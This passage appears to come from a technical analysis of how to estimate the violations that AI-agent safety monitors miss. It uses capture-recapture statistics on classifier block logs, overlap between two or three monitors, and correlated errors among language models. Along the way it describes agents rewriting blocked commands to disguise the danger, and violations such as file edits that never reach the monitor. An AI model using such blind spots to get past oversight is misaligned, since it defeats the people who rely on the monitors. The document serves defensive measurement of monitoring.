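An agent might rewrite a blocked command in a way that makes the danger harder to recognise, which would lower the catch rate on retries. Auto mode's classifier also receives the session's earlier tool calls, so it judges a retry with different information than it had for the first attempt. According to Anthropic, if the user names the blocked action and its specifics, the classifier can treat that as approval. A retry that then succeeds may no longer be a violation, but the log would look the same as it does after a miss.

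Some repeated blocks may not come from separate decisions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a version of auto mode in which the classifier's decision to deny a network host lasted for the rest of the turn in an interactive session, and for the rest of the run in a non-interactive one. If a log counts each refused connection as a block, the chance that a retry in that period is blocked is 100 percent by design, so the ratio of repeats measures only how often agents try again.

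Researchers who work with police data call this effect contagion. The Poisson method underestimates the number of people never caught if an arrest makes a person more likely to be arrested again, and overestimates it if an arrest makes that less likely.

Data in *Point and interval estimation of the population size* (van der Heijden, Bustami and colleagues, 2003) show the size of the second effect. The study covered illegal immigrants apprehended by police in four Dutch cities in 1995. Among those the authorities did not manage to expel, police caught 1,645 once and 183 twice. Among those they did expel, police caught 1,999 once and only 33 twice, because few returned to be caught again. Chao's formula would give a minimum of about 7,400 unseen people for the first group and 60,500 for the second. The groups may differ in other ways, but expulsion alone could produce a gap of that kind. The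 researchers analysed only the people who had not been expelled.

An agent that abandons a task after one block resembles the expelled group. If a developer changes the instruction sent with a denial so that more agents stop, fewer sessions have two blocks and the estimate of unseen sessions rises, even if the monitor and the agents' first attempts stay the same.

### Limits on the number of blocks

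Many products also stop an agent after repeated blocks, which cuts the counts short. Auto mode pauses after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and users cannot change these limits. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count, but the session total resets only when it reaches its own limit. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

Codex has a similar rule with different thresholds. It interrupts the agent's current turn after 3 consecutive denials or 10 denials within the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Differences in repeated blocks between the two products would therefore partly reflect these rules.

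If the invented company's monitor paused after three blocks in a row, some of the 20 sessions with three blocks could not have had a fourth. If all 20 hit the limit, only 380 of the 400 blocks could have led to another. The product of *s* and *g* then becomes 100 / 380, or 0.263, and the lowest possible catch rate rises from 25 to 26 percent. With that correction, the retry model predicts about 221 sessions with one block, 58 with two and 21 with three, very close to the log. This close fit does not help to choose a catch rate, because every pair of *s* and *g* with that product fits equally well.

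The correction is small here, but the company could not be sure when to apply it, because a log without allowed actions does not show whether three blocks came in a row. An agent might have read a file between its second and third attempts, which would have reset the count. False alarms also count towards the limit, so a session might pause after two false alarms and one violation. Reviewers would then record one confirmed violation for that session, although the monitor had stopped the session from going further.

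The rules also differ between types of session. In non-interactive runs, there may be no user to ask. Anthropic originally described such runs in auto mode as ending at the limit, but according to its current documentation, the blocked action does not run and the agent keeps working. A log that mixes interactive and non-interactive sessions, or spans a change in the rules, combines block counts that have different upper limits.

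### False alarms and duplicate records

Chao's bound depends on the square of the number of sessions with one block, so errors in that count have a large effect. If 40 of the 220 single blocks that reviewers confirmed were actually false alarms, correcting the count would lower it by 18 percent and the bound by a third, from 403 to 180² / (2 × 60) = 270.

False alarms among the repeated blocks instead make the bound too low. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, repeated denials for the same destination usually mean that the classifier lacks context, so such repeats are likely to be false alarms. If 20 of the 60 sessions with two blocks were false alarms, removing them would raise the bound to 220² / (2 × 40), or 605.

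Duplicate records also distort the counts. Dutch police files sometimes listed one arrest twice, and the police had to clean the files before van der Heijden and colleagues could use them. A duplicate moves a person from the group caught once to the group caught twice, which makes the unseen population look smaller. If 20 of the company's 60 double blocks were single blocks that the software had logged twice, the correct bound would be 240² / (2 × 40), or 720.

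The retry estimate is less sensitive to mislabelled blocks. Removing the 40 false alarms among the single blocks raises the product from 0.25 to 0.28, and removing the 20 double false alarms lowers it to 0.22. Duplicates matter more, because each one looks exactly like a retry that the monitor caught. Removing the 20 duplicates lowers the product to 80 / 380, or 0.21.

### Violations with no chance of a block

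Estimates of this kind cover only cases that could have entered the log. Van der Heijden and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps a gun buried at home. That person has no chance of being arrested, so arrest records provide no basis for estimating how many such people there are.

Some agent actions also never reach the monitor. In OpenAI's snapshot, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and never went to the monitor. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, 51 of 142 violations bypassed auto mode's classifier. No number of repeated blocks would have shown how many violations bypassed it.

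The retry model's 25 percent minimum comes entirely from violations the monitor had already blocked once, so it applies to all violations only if the monitor has the same chance of blocking each. Suppose agents attempted 800 violations through shell commands, the monitor blocked half, and the agents gave up after half of those blocks. This matches the middle row of the retry table and produces the 400 blocks in the log. If the agents also committed 3,200 violations through file edits that the monitor never checked, the log would be the same, but the catch rate would be 400 / 4,000, or 10 percent, which is below the 25 percent minimum.

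The omission can matter for agents, because an edit that skips the monitor still takes effect and can do as much harm as a shell command. Van der Heijden and colleagues argue that the omission matters little for guns, because a gun hidden well enough to rule out arrest no longer threatens anyone.

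## Estimating misses from the overlap of two monitors

One monitor's blocks, however many there are, aren't enough to estimate both its catch rate and the number of violations. Adding a second monitor makes this possible if both monitors judge the same actions and catch violations independently of each other. The method compares their two lists of catches, so neither monitor has to record the actions it allowed.

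Suppose the invented company adds monitor B, which judges the same 1,000,000 actions as the original monitor, A, but cannot block them. B flags 3,000 actions, and reviewers confirm 300 of them as violations. A blocked 240 of those 300 and allowed the other 60.

### The Lincoln-Petersen estimate

If B's 300 catches are a representative sample of all violations, A's catch rate on that sample should be close to its catch rate overall. The calculation runs as follows:

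- A blocked 240 of B's 300 catches, so its estimated catch rate is 80 percent.
- A blocked 400 violations in total. If that is 80 percent of all violations, there were 400 / 0.8 = 500.
- The two monitors together caught 460 different violations, so both missed about 40.
- A missed those 40 and the 60 that only B caught. That makes 100 misses, a miss rate of 20 percent.

| | B caught | B missed | Total |
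|---|---|---|---|
| A caught | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| A missed | 60 | 40 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |
| Total | 300 | 200 (estimated) | 500 (estimated) |

The number of violations that neither monitor caught is the missing cell, and the company cannot count it. If the monitors are independent, the two rows have the same proportions, so

missing cell = (A only × B only) / both = (160 × 60) / 240 = 40

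Statisticians call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, after work that Petersen published in 1896 and Lincoln in 1930. It is the simplest form of capture-recapture, in which ecologists catch, mark and release some animals, then check what share of a later catch is marked. Here, A's blocks are the marks and B's flags are the second catch.

The formula has no answer if the two monitors share no catches, and it is unstable if they share only a few. Sangnawakij, Lerdsuwansri and colleagues (2026), in *Two-way capture-recapture methods with emphasis on the bootstrap*, describe a correction that Chapman proposed in 1951, which adds one to the number of shared catches:

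missing cell = (A only × B only) / (both + 1)

With 240 shared catches, the result is 39.8 instead of 40. The correction matters more in a week with few catches. If A caught 8 violations, B caught 6 and they shared 2, the Lincoln-Petersen total would be 24 and Chapman's would be 20. One more shared catch would lower the Lincoln-Petersen total to 16.

The usual variance of Chapman's total is

(A's catches + 1) × (B's catches + 1) × A only × B only / ((both + 1)² × (both + 2))

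For the company, the variance is about 82, which gives a standard deviation of 9.1. The 95 percent confidence interval is 482 to 518 violations, so A's miss rate for the month is between 17 and 23 percent. This interval accounts for chance but not for error that arises if the method's assumptions don't hold.

With few shared catches, the interval itself becomes unreliable. Sangnawakij and colleagues estimated the number of suicides in Cambodia in 2012 from two newspapers, which reported 158 between them but only 12 in common. Chapman's formula gives a total of 534, with an interval from 300 to 769. The researchers also used a form of bootstrap, simulating new pairs of lists, including the cases missing from both, and recalculating the total each time. This gave an interval from 360 to 941. In their simulations with known totals, bootstrap intervals of this kind contained the true total at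 a rate closer to the intended one.

### The method in software inspection

Software engineers adopted capture-recapture to estimate how many defects their checks had missed. In 1972, Mills proposed planting artificial defects in a program and counting how many of them testers found. In 1973, Basin used two testers instead of planted defects, treating the defects the first tester found as the marked animals. According to the review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Eick and colleagues first applied the method to software inspections in 1992, with reviewers who read the same design document separately before meeting to discuss it.

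Eick and colleagues had no documents with a known number of defects, so they checked their estimates against the inspectors' impressions, and the two agreed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested estimates more strictly, using inspections of eight versions of requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. Software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center did the inspections, with six to eight people reading each version. The researchers formed every possible team of a given size from these readers and compared each team's estimate with the true number of defects.

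The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator met the researchers' standard of a median error within 20 percent and no extreme outliers. A company with two monitors is like a team of two inspectors. It may have more data, with hundreds of violations to work with, but Briand and colleagues found that having more defects mainly reduced the extreme errors and had little effect on the typical error.

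### Conditions for a correct estimate

Maxim, Harrington and Kennedy (1981), in *A Capture-Recapture Approach for Estimation of Detection Probabilities in Aerial Surveys*, applied the method where no ground truth existed. They said it requires independent detections and no false positives. R Documentation's *vChapman*, a help page for statistical software, adds that the population must be closed, individuals must keep their marks, and all individuals must have the same chance of capture on at least one occasion unless they mix completely between occasions. Each condition has a counterpart for agent monitors.

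Independence means that A catches the same share of the violations B catches as of the violations B misses. In the example, both shares must be 80 percent. The company can observe only the first, so it cannot test the assumption from its two lists of violations. If the monitors tend to catch the same violations, the estimated miss rate is too low, and if they specialise in different ones, it is too high. *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests* (Böhning and Patilea, 2008) found that medical screening data often did not support independence.

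The overlap estimate can still be correct when some violations are harder to catch than others, as long as one monitor catches all kinds equally well. Suppose half the violations are disguised, and A catches 95 percent of the plain ones but only 65 percent of the disguised ones. If B catches 60 percent of each kind, half of its catches are also disguised, and the estimate of A's catch rate, 80 percent, is correct. If B also catches a smaller share of the disguised violations, its catches include too many plain ones, and the estimate for A is too high.

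A closed population means both lists must draw from the same set of violations. Suppose B's log started and ended two weeks after A's. Only about 150 of B's 300 catches would fall in the period when both logs were running. A would have blocked 120 of those 150, still 80 percent. But dividing the 120 matches by all 300 of B's catches would put A's catch rate at 40 percent.

Both monitors must also judge each action regardless of what the other decides. Auto mode's two stages fail this condition because the slower check sees only what the fast filter has flagged. It can never catch a violation that the filter missed, so the count for "B only" is zero and the formula always gives zero violations missed by both. If B instead reviews only completed actions, it never sees what A blocked, so the monitors share no catches and the Lincoln-Petersen formula divides by zero. Even when two monitors run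 side by side, the estimate excludes violations that reach neither of them, such as file edits exempt from both.

### Matching the two lists

The company has to recognise when A and B caught the same violation. Suppose 24 of the 240 shared catches fail to match because the monitors' logs give the same action different identifiers. The company would then count 216 shared catches, and A's estimated miss rate would rise from 20 to 28 percent. In *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches*, Seber, Huakau and Simmons (2000) address the same error in lists of people with diabetes, where a mistyped detail can hide a match. They compare this error to an animal losing its tag, and they estimate the error rate together with the population size.

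The two monitors may also count violations differently. If an agent tries a forbidden deletion three times, A may log three blocks while B, which reads the whole session, raises one alert. The company must decide whether to count attempts or sessions before it compares the lists.

If the company cannot match individual violations at all, it may still be able to use the number each monitor caught in each session. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, solved this problem for manufactured items that two inspectors check independently. Items with more defects tend to produce higher counts from both inspectors. The strength of that tendency shows how much the inspectors catch:

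A's catch rate = covariance of the two counts / B's average count

The covariance measures how much the two counts rise and fall together. The formula assumes that the number of defects per item follows a Poisson distribution with the same average for every item. Agent sessions are unlikely to meet that assumption, since the blocks in the invented log clustered in a small group of sessions. If the variance of the number of violations per session is 1.5 times its average, rather than equal to it, the formula gives a catch rate of 75 percent when the true rate is 50 percent.

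### False alarms in the lists

Capture-recapture treats every entry as a real violation, so someone has to review what each monitor flagged. Suppose reviewers check A's 5,000 blocks but not B's 3,000 flags. They confirm 400 violations among A's blocks, and B flagged 240 of those. The formula then gives 400 × 3,000 / 240 = 5,000 violations, ten times the earlier estimate, and A's miss rate appears to be 92 percent instead of 20 percent.

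The estimate is ten times too large because only one in ten of B's flags is a violation. If A's list has no false alarms, those in B's list multiply the estimated total by 1/(B's precision). Ecologists see the same error in genetic surveys, where a misread sample creates a "ghost" animal that is never caught again.

Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, demonstrated the effect on the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. They tested how well a search of the proof's source text could estimate how often its files use statements from other files. The compiled files gave a complete list of those uses, which they used as both the second list and the true count. A simple text search with 81.8 percent precision gave an estimate 1.22 times the true number, and a better search with 87.4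 percent precision gave one 1.14 times the true number. The simple search found only 16 percent of the uses and the better one 45 percent, but by the algebra those shares do not affect the size of the error.

If nobody reviews either list, the estimate of A's catch rate depends mainly on how often the two monitors raise the same false alarm. If their false alarms are independent, about 12 coincide, and A's catch rate appears to be 252 / 3,000, or 8 percent. If A also raises half of B's 2,700 false alarms, its catch rate appears to be 53 percent, although A is equally good at catching violations in both cases.

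Small reviewing errors matter too. Suppose 30 of B's 300 confirmed violations were actually harmless and A had correctly allowed all 30. B then caught 270 violations, of which A missed 30, so A's estimated miss rate should have been 11 percent instead of 20. Mislabeling one case in ten nearly doubles the estimate because all the mistakes fall among the 60 cases that only B flagged. Errors of that size are realistic, since a person and a language model disagreed on 6 of 50 labels in the stress test of auto mode by Ji and colleagues.

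### A test on 1,053 known violations

An Anthropic study published in August 2026 makes it possible to compare the overlap estimate with the truth. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did not run anything dangerous. Auto mode judged the same 1,053 commands.

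The testers blocked 143 commands and auto mode blocked 937. Auto mode alone blocked 800, and the testers alone blocked 6, so both blocked 137. Subtracting the 943 commands blocked by at least one of them from the total number of commands gives the number that neither blocked.

| | Testers blocked | Testers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
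| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Anthropic did not publish an overlap estimate. What follows is arithmetic on its counts, treating the testers as the second monitor.

A company with only the two lists of blocks would know about 943 dangerous commands but not the 110 on neither list. Using the Lincoln-Petersen formula, it would estimate that number as 800 × 6 / 137, or 35. Auto mode blocked 137 of the testers' 143 catches, so its estimated miss rate would be 6 / 143, or 4.2 percent. Its true miss rate on these commands was 116 / 1,053, or 11.0 percent. The next table uses Chapman's form, which gives almost the same estimates, with 95 percent intervals from the variance formula.

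| | Estimate from the overlap | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that both missed | 35 (4 to 65) | 110 |
| All dangerous commands | 978 (947 to 1,008) | 1,053 |
| Auto mode's miss rate | 4.2% (1.1% to 7.1%) | 11.0% |
| Testers' miss rate | 85.4% (84.9% to 85.8%) | 86.4% |

All four true values lie outside their intervals. The variance formula is rough here because the testers alone caught only six commands. But calculating an interval directly from 6 misses in 143 gives about 2 to 9 percent, which also excludes the true miss rate.

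The estimate failed because the testers and auto mode were not independent. Auto mode blocked 95.8 percent of the commands that testers blocked but only 87.9 percent of those that testers approved. If it had missed the same share of both groups, it would have missed about 16 of the 143 commands that testers blocked, instead of 6. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in 100. Some commands were probably easier for both the testers and auto mode to recognise as dangerous.

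Session length does not explain the result. Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This decline did not bias the estimate, because auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

The estimated total was only 7 percent too low, but auto mode's estimated miss rate was less than half its true value. Auto mode's misses are the total minus its 937 catches, so the estimate of its misses was too low by the same number of commands as the total. That left about 41 misses instead of 116. Overlap estimates are therefore least reliable for monitors that miss the fewest commands. For the testers, who missed most of the commands, the same error changed the miss rate by only one percentage point.

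The study is a limited guide to other monitors. The commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous, and testers working outside their own projects may be less careful than developers with something to lose. Anthropic, which sells auto mode, reported the results itself and did not say how many different commands the prompts contained. If the prompts repeated a few commands many times, the results carry less information than 1,053 separate cases would, and the intervals should be wider. The counts still show that the method can understate a miss rate by a factor of 2.6 even when every violation is certain and the records match exactly.

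### What overlap shows without independence

As with the CT and MRI scans, the two lists still give the ratio of the catch rates, whether or not the monitors are independent. Auto mode's catch rate was 6.55 times the testers' (937 / 143), with a 95 percent interval from 5.6 to 7.6. The catch rates calculated from the known total, 89.0 percent for auto mode and 13.6 percent for the testers, have the same ratio.

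*Comparing dichotomous screening tests* (Chock, Irwig and colleagues, 1997) shows that when two tests are given to the same people, such data also give an unbiased ratio of the false alarm rates. The paper then calculates how many extra false alarms the more sensitive test raises for each extra case it finds. In the invented deployment, A catches 100 more violations than B and raises 1,900 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra catch. The figure of 19 would change if agents attempted violations more or less often.

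The catch rates of two monitors can be compared even if the monitors judge different actions. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (2021) describes trials that randomly assign people to one test or the other. Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, who wrote the paper, credit Schatzkin and colleagues with showing that, when the groups have equal size and prevalence, the ratio of detected cases estimates the ratio of catch rates. A company could likewise assign sessions at random to monitor A or B.

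Randomly assigned groups may not stay comparable, however. In a cervical screening trial that van de Ven and colleagues reanalysed, more women withdrew from the group assigned to have a health worker take their sample than from the group assigned to take their own. If the women who withdrew were at higher risk, the two groups no longer had the same prevalence. Developers could cause the same problem by switching off the more intrusive monitor. Agents that retry after a block could also cause it, because retries add more violations to the group whose monitor blocks more.

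A ratio does not give either miss rate. Assuming that two or three monitors together catch nearly everything does give one, but it can be far too low. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* used three tests and reported absolute catch rates by treating disease as almost absent in people who were negative on all of them. The same assumption applied to the 943 commands that auto mode or a tester blocked would put auto mode's miss rate at 6 / 943, or 0.6 percent, when the true figure was 11.0 percent.

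As a minimum, though, the 0.6 percent is valid. Any violation that neither monitor caught adds one to A's misses and one to the total, which can only raise A's miss rate. Therefore, without assuming independence,

A's miss rate ≥ B only / violations that either monitor caught

For the testers, the minimum is 800 / 943, or 84.8 percent, close to their true miss rate of 86.4 percent. The minimum is much more informative for the testers than for auto mode because auto mode caught most of what the testers missed, and they caught little of what got past auto mode. In the invented deployment, B caught 60 violations that A did not, so A missed at least 60 of 460, or 13 percent, if the reviewers labelled them correctly.

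## When monitors miss the same things

In the invented deployment, the overlap between monitors A and B gives an estimated miss rate of 20 percent for A, assuming they miss violations independently. This estimate is too low if B tends to miss the same violations as A.

### Why monitors share blind spots

Some violations are hard for any monitor to recognise. Suppose 250 of 500 violations are plain and 250 are disguised. Monitor A catches 90 percent of the plain ones and 70 percent of the disguised ones, while monitor B catches 80 and 40 percent. Within each kind, whether A catches a violation is independent of whether B does.

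| | Plain | Disguised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both caught | 180 | 70 | 250 |
| Only A caught | 45 | 105 | 150 |
| Only B caught | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Neither caught | 5 | 45 | 50 |

The Lincoln-Petersen formula gives the right answer for each kind separately: 45 × 20 / 180 = 5 and 105 × 30 / 70 = 45. For the totals it gives 150 × 50 / 250 = 30 instead of 50, so A's estimated miss rate is 17 percent instead of 20. A company can avoid this error by estimating each kind of violation separately, but only if its records show the kind. They may show which tool the agent used, but probably not how well a command was disguised.

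Monitors also share blind spots when they read the same material. Auto mode's classifier does not see tool results, so a second monitor with the same input could not use them either. In tests by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, most violations were of rules stated in neither the request nor the earlier tool outputs. Two monitors that read only the request and those outputs would have little basis for recognising such violations, even if their models were very different.

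The models may be related. A company might build both monitors on models from one developer, or train one on the other's verdicts. Any gap in one monitor's training is then likely to appear in the other.

### How often language models make the same errors

Studies of language models answering questions suggest that shared errors are common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were both more accurate.

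This measure does not apply directly to monitors. A monitor can only allow or block an action, so two monitors that miss the same violation always give the same wrong answer. The relevant measure for monitors is how often both are wrong about the same action.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more models agree than their accuracy alone would produce. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not explain the trend. If monitors follow the same pattern, better models will miss fewer violations but make the overlap estimate less reliable.

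*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. By a standard formula, the nine models' votes were therefore equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes.

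Kohli also estimated that a majority vote would have been about 94 percent accurate if the models had been independent. The actual figure was 72 percent. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much the annotators disagreed, explained only 6.8 percent of that gap, or 13.5 percent when Kohli divided the items more finely. Some of the shared errors may be debatable, because a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. Even so, certain items appear to be hard for models for reasons that human disagreement does not reveal, so a company could not remove the dependence between errors just by sorting violations by how hard they look to its reviewers.

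Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much such a correlation matters. They studied pairs of models that both accept the same false claim, which corresponds to two monitors allowing the same violation. If the monitors' miss rates are *a* and *b* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then

share that both miss = *a* × *b* + *ρ* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

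The product *a* × *b* is the share of violations that both monitors would miss if they were independent, and the rest of the shared misses come from correlation. Suppose that, over 500 violations, A's true miss rate is 20 percent and B's is 40 percent. If the monitors are independent, both miss the same 40 violations. If the correlation is 0.26, they share about 65 misses, and the overlap estimate of A's miss rate is 12 percent. If it is 0.36, they share about 75, and the estimate is 8 percent.

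Those two correlations come from the same paper, in which Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 openly available models on five sets of true and false claims. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, at 9.8 and 8.9 percent. With another type, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

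A company that wants fewer violations to get past both monitors may therefore gain more from a more accurate second monitor than from one in a different family. But an estimate of the miss rate depends on how correlated the monitors' errors are, and reading internal activity instead of written answers did not lower that correlation. Probe errors had an average correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.25 for written answers.

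The same paper describes a way to count some shared errors without labels. Each model judges a claim and its opposite separately, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both must share an error. The count is a minimum because it leaves out cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A company could ask its monitors separately whether an action is permitted and whether it is forbidden. If a monitor answered yes to both, the contradiction would not show which answer was wrong, so it would not show that the monitor had missed a violation.

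Unlike these experiments, the test with 1,053 dangerous commands tested monitors on agents' actions. Its counts give a correlation of only 0.09 between auto mode's misses and the testers' misses, yet the overlap estimate of auto mode's miss rate was less than half the true value. The correlation looks small partly because the two miss rates, 11 and 86 percent, are so far apart that it could not have exceeded 0.14.

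### The odds ratio between two monitors

The odds ratio is a more useful measure of dependence here because it shows directly how far the overlap estimate is off. Among the violations that B caught, A caught 240 and missed 60, so the odds that A catches one of them are 4 to 1. Among those that B missed, A caught 160 and missed an unknown number *x*. The odds ratio divides the odds in the group B caught by the odds in the group B missed:

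odds ratio = (240 / 60) / (160 / *x*) = (both × missing cell) / (A only × B only)

Rearranging gives

missing cell = odds ratio × (A only × B only) / both

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate assumes an odds ratio of 1. If the ratio is 2, the true number of violations that both monitors missed is twice the estimate. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) uses this relationship to replace the assumption of independence with a weaker one. The analyst states a range for the odds ratio, calculates the corresponding range of totals and widens it to allow for chance.

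For the 1,053 commands, the odds ratio is 137 × 110 / (800 × 6), or 3.14. This equals the true number of commands that both missed, 110, divided by the estimate of 35. The ratio is imprecise because testers alone caught only six commands, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 7.3. If one monitor misses 20 percent of violations and the other misses 40 percent, the correlations of 0.26 and 0.36 correspond to odds ratios of about 3.7 and 6.7.

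Each row of this table fits the invented deployment's two lists equally well.

| Odds ratio | Missed by both | Missed by A | All violations | A's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 80 | 480 | 17% |
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| 2 | 80 | 140 | 540 | 26% |
| 3.14 | 126 | 186 | 586 | 32% |
| 6.7 | 268 | 328 | 728 | 45% |

If the company used the whole interval from the tester study, 1.4 to 7.3, it would report a miss rate between 22 and 47 percent. But that interval describes one monitor paired with human testers on one set of commands. A and B may fall outside it, because two language models that read the same transcript could be more alike than a monitor and a human tester.

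The range is only as reliable as the limits chosen for the odds ratio. If a company had only the lists of commands that auto mode and the testers blocked, and assumed an odds ratio between 1 and 2, it would have estimated auto mode's miss rate at between 4.2 and 7.5 percent. The true rate was 11.0 percent. An upper limit of 4 would have extended the range to 13.5 percent and included the true rate, but the two lists contain no evidence for choosing 4 over 2.

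A company may be more confident about the direction of the dependence than about its size. If it has good reason to think that A and B tend to catch the same violations, it can assume that the odds ratio is at least 1 and treat the Lincoln-Petersen estimate as a minimum. A's miss rate is then at least 20 percent, apart from chance and labelling errors, compared with at least 13 percent without any assumption about dependence. The argument fails if the monitors specialise, for example if A mostly catches deletions and B mostly catches leaks, because the odds ratio can then be below 1.

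### Adding a third monitor

A third monitor, C, would let the company partly check whether A and B are independent. Suppose C judges the same actions as A and B, and reviewers confirm 290 of its flags as violations.

| | C caught | C missed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both caught | 180 | 60 |
| Only A caught | 60 | 100 |
| Only B caught | 30 | 30 |
| Neither A nor B caught | 20 | unknown |

The counts for A and B are the same as before, but C found 20 violations that neither caught. All four counts are known for the violations C caught, so the company can calculate the odds ratio between A and B in this group, which is 180 × 20 / (60 × 30) = 2. Within this group, at least, A and B tend to catch the same violations.

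If the odds ratio is also 2 among the violations C missed, the unknown count must be 100, because 60 × 100 / (100 × 30) = 2. A then missed 180 of 580 violations, or 31 percent. In general,

missing cell = (all three × A only × B only × C only) / (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only)

which here is (180 × 100 × 30 × 20) / (60 × 60 × 30) = 100. The result depends on seven counts, some of them small, so it is imprecise. An approximate 95 percent interval for the missing cell is 45 to 222, which puts A's miss rate between 24 and 43 percent.

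Statisticians usually derive this formula from a log-linear model, in which the logarithm of each expected count is a sum of eight terms: a baseline, one for each of the three monitors, one for each pair and one for all three together. Each pair term describes how strongly two monitors' catches are associated. The last term, the three-way interaction, describes whether the odds ratio between two monitors changes with the third monitor's verdict. Only seven counts are observed, so the analyst has to drop at least one term, usually the three-way interaction.

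Dropping more terms gives narrower intervals but can introduce a large error. Suppose the company assumed that C is independent of both A and B. It could then combine A and B into one list and compare it with C's, which gives a missing cell of 190 × 20 / 270, or about 14, instead of 100. The data contradict this assumption, because C caught 75 percent of the violations that both A and B caught but only 37.5 percent of those that A caught and B missed. If C were independent of the other two, those shares would be about equal.

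### An assumption that the data cannot test

The company has no similar check on the three-way interaction. If the odds ratio between A and B is 1 among the violations C missed, the missing cell is 50 and A's miss rate is 25 percent. If the odds ratio is 4, the missing cell is 200 and the miss rate is 41 percent. The model reproduces the seven observed counts exactly in both cases, so its fit can't show which odds ratio is right. A longer log would make the seven counts more precise but would still contain no violation that all three monitors missed.

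Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) argue in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that every capture-recapture estimate depends on an assumption of this kind, which links the cases on at least one list to the cases on none. They advise analysts to state the assumption, defend it using what they know about how the lists came about, and give no estimate if they cannot defend any such assumption.

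Their main example is the number of civilians killed in the Kosovo war between March and June 1999. Four lists together named 4,400 people. When the researchers left out the interaction among all four lists, they estimated 16,941 deaths, with a 95 percent interval from 5,304 to 28,579. When they instead assumed that two lists based on refugee interviews were independent, they estimated 9,691, with an interval from 8,074 to 11,308.

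The researchers preferred to assume that two lists were independent because they could give reasons for it. The two organisations had interviewed people in similar places and made no effort to include or exclude each other's witnesses. With four lists, leaving out the highest-order interaction means assuming that certain ratios of odds ratios are equal, which is hard to judge from knowledge of the interviews. The researchers then tested their preferred assumption by allowing some dependence between the two lists, and an odds ratio of about 1.4 instead of 1 raised the estimate from 9,691 to 12,942.

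Some evidence suggests that estimates based on pairwise correlations understate how often language models all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model that Chen fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3 percent of the problems. Chen also proved that two groups of three or more models can have identical error rates and pairwise correlations but fail together at different rates.

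The gap between 5.2 and 2.3 suggests that language models fail together more often than their pairwise overlaps imply, in which case the company's estimate of 100 would be too low. The ratio of the two figures can't be used to correct that estimate, because Chen's statistical model isn't log-linear. The result also comes from just 17 problems, and the gap grew with the number of models, so three monitors might show much less of it.

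### Latent class models

All the estimates so far require people to review what the monitors flagged, but a latent class model uses only the pattern of flags. It treats each action as belonging to one of two unobserved groups, violations and harmless actions, and estimates every monitor's catch rate and false alarm rate. Hui and Walter developed the method to evaluate medical diagnostic tests when there is no definitive test to check them against.

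With the symbols used earlier, *p* for prevalence, *c* for a catch rate and *f* for a false alarm rate, the share of actions that both A and B flag is

*p* × *c*ᴬ × *c*ᴮ + (1 − *p*) × *f*ᴬ × *f*ᴮ

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* uses this form of the equation for blood tests. Similar equations give the shares that only A flags, only B flags and neither flags. The analyst then looks for values of the unknown rates that reproduce all the observed shares.

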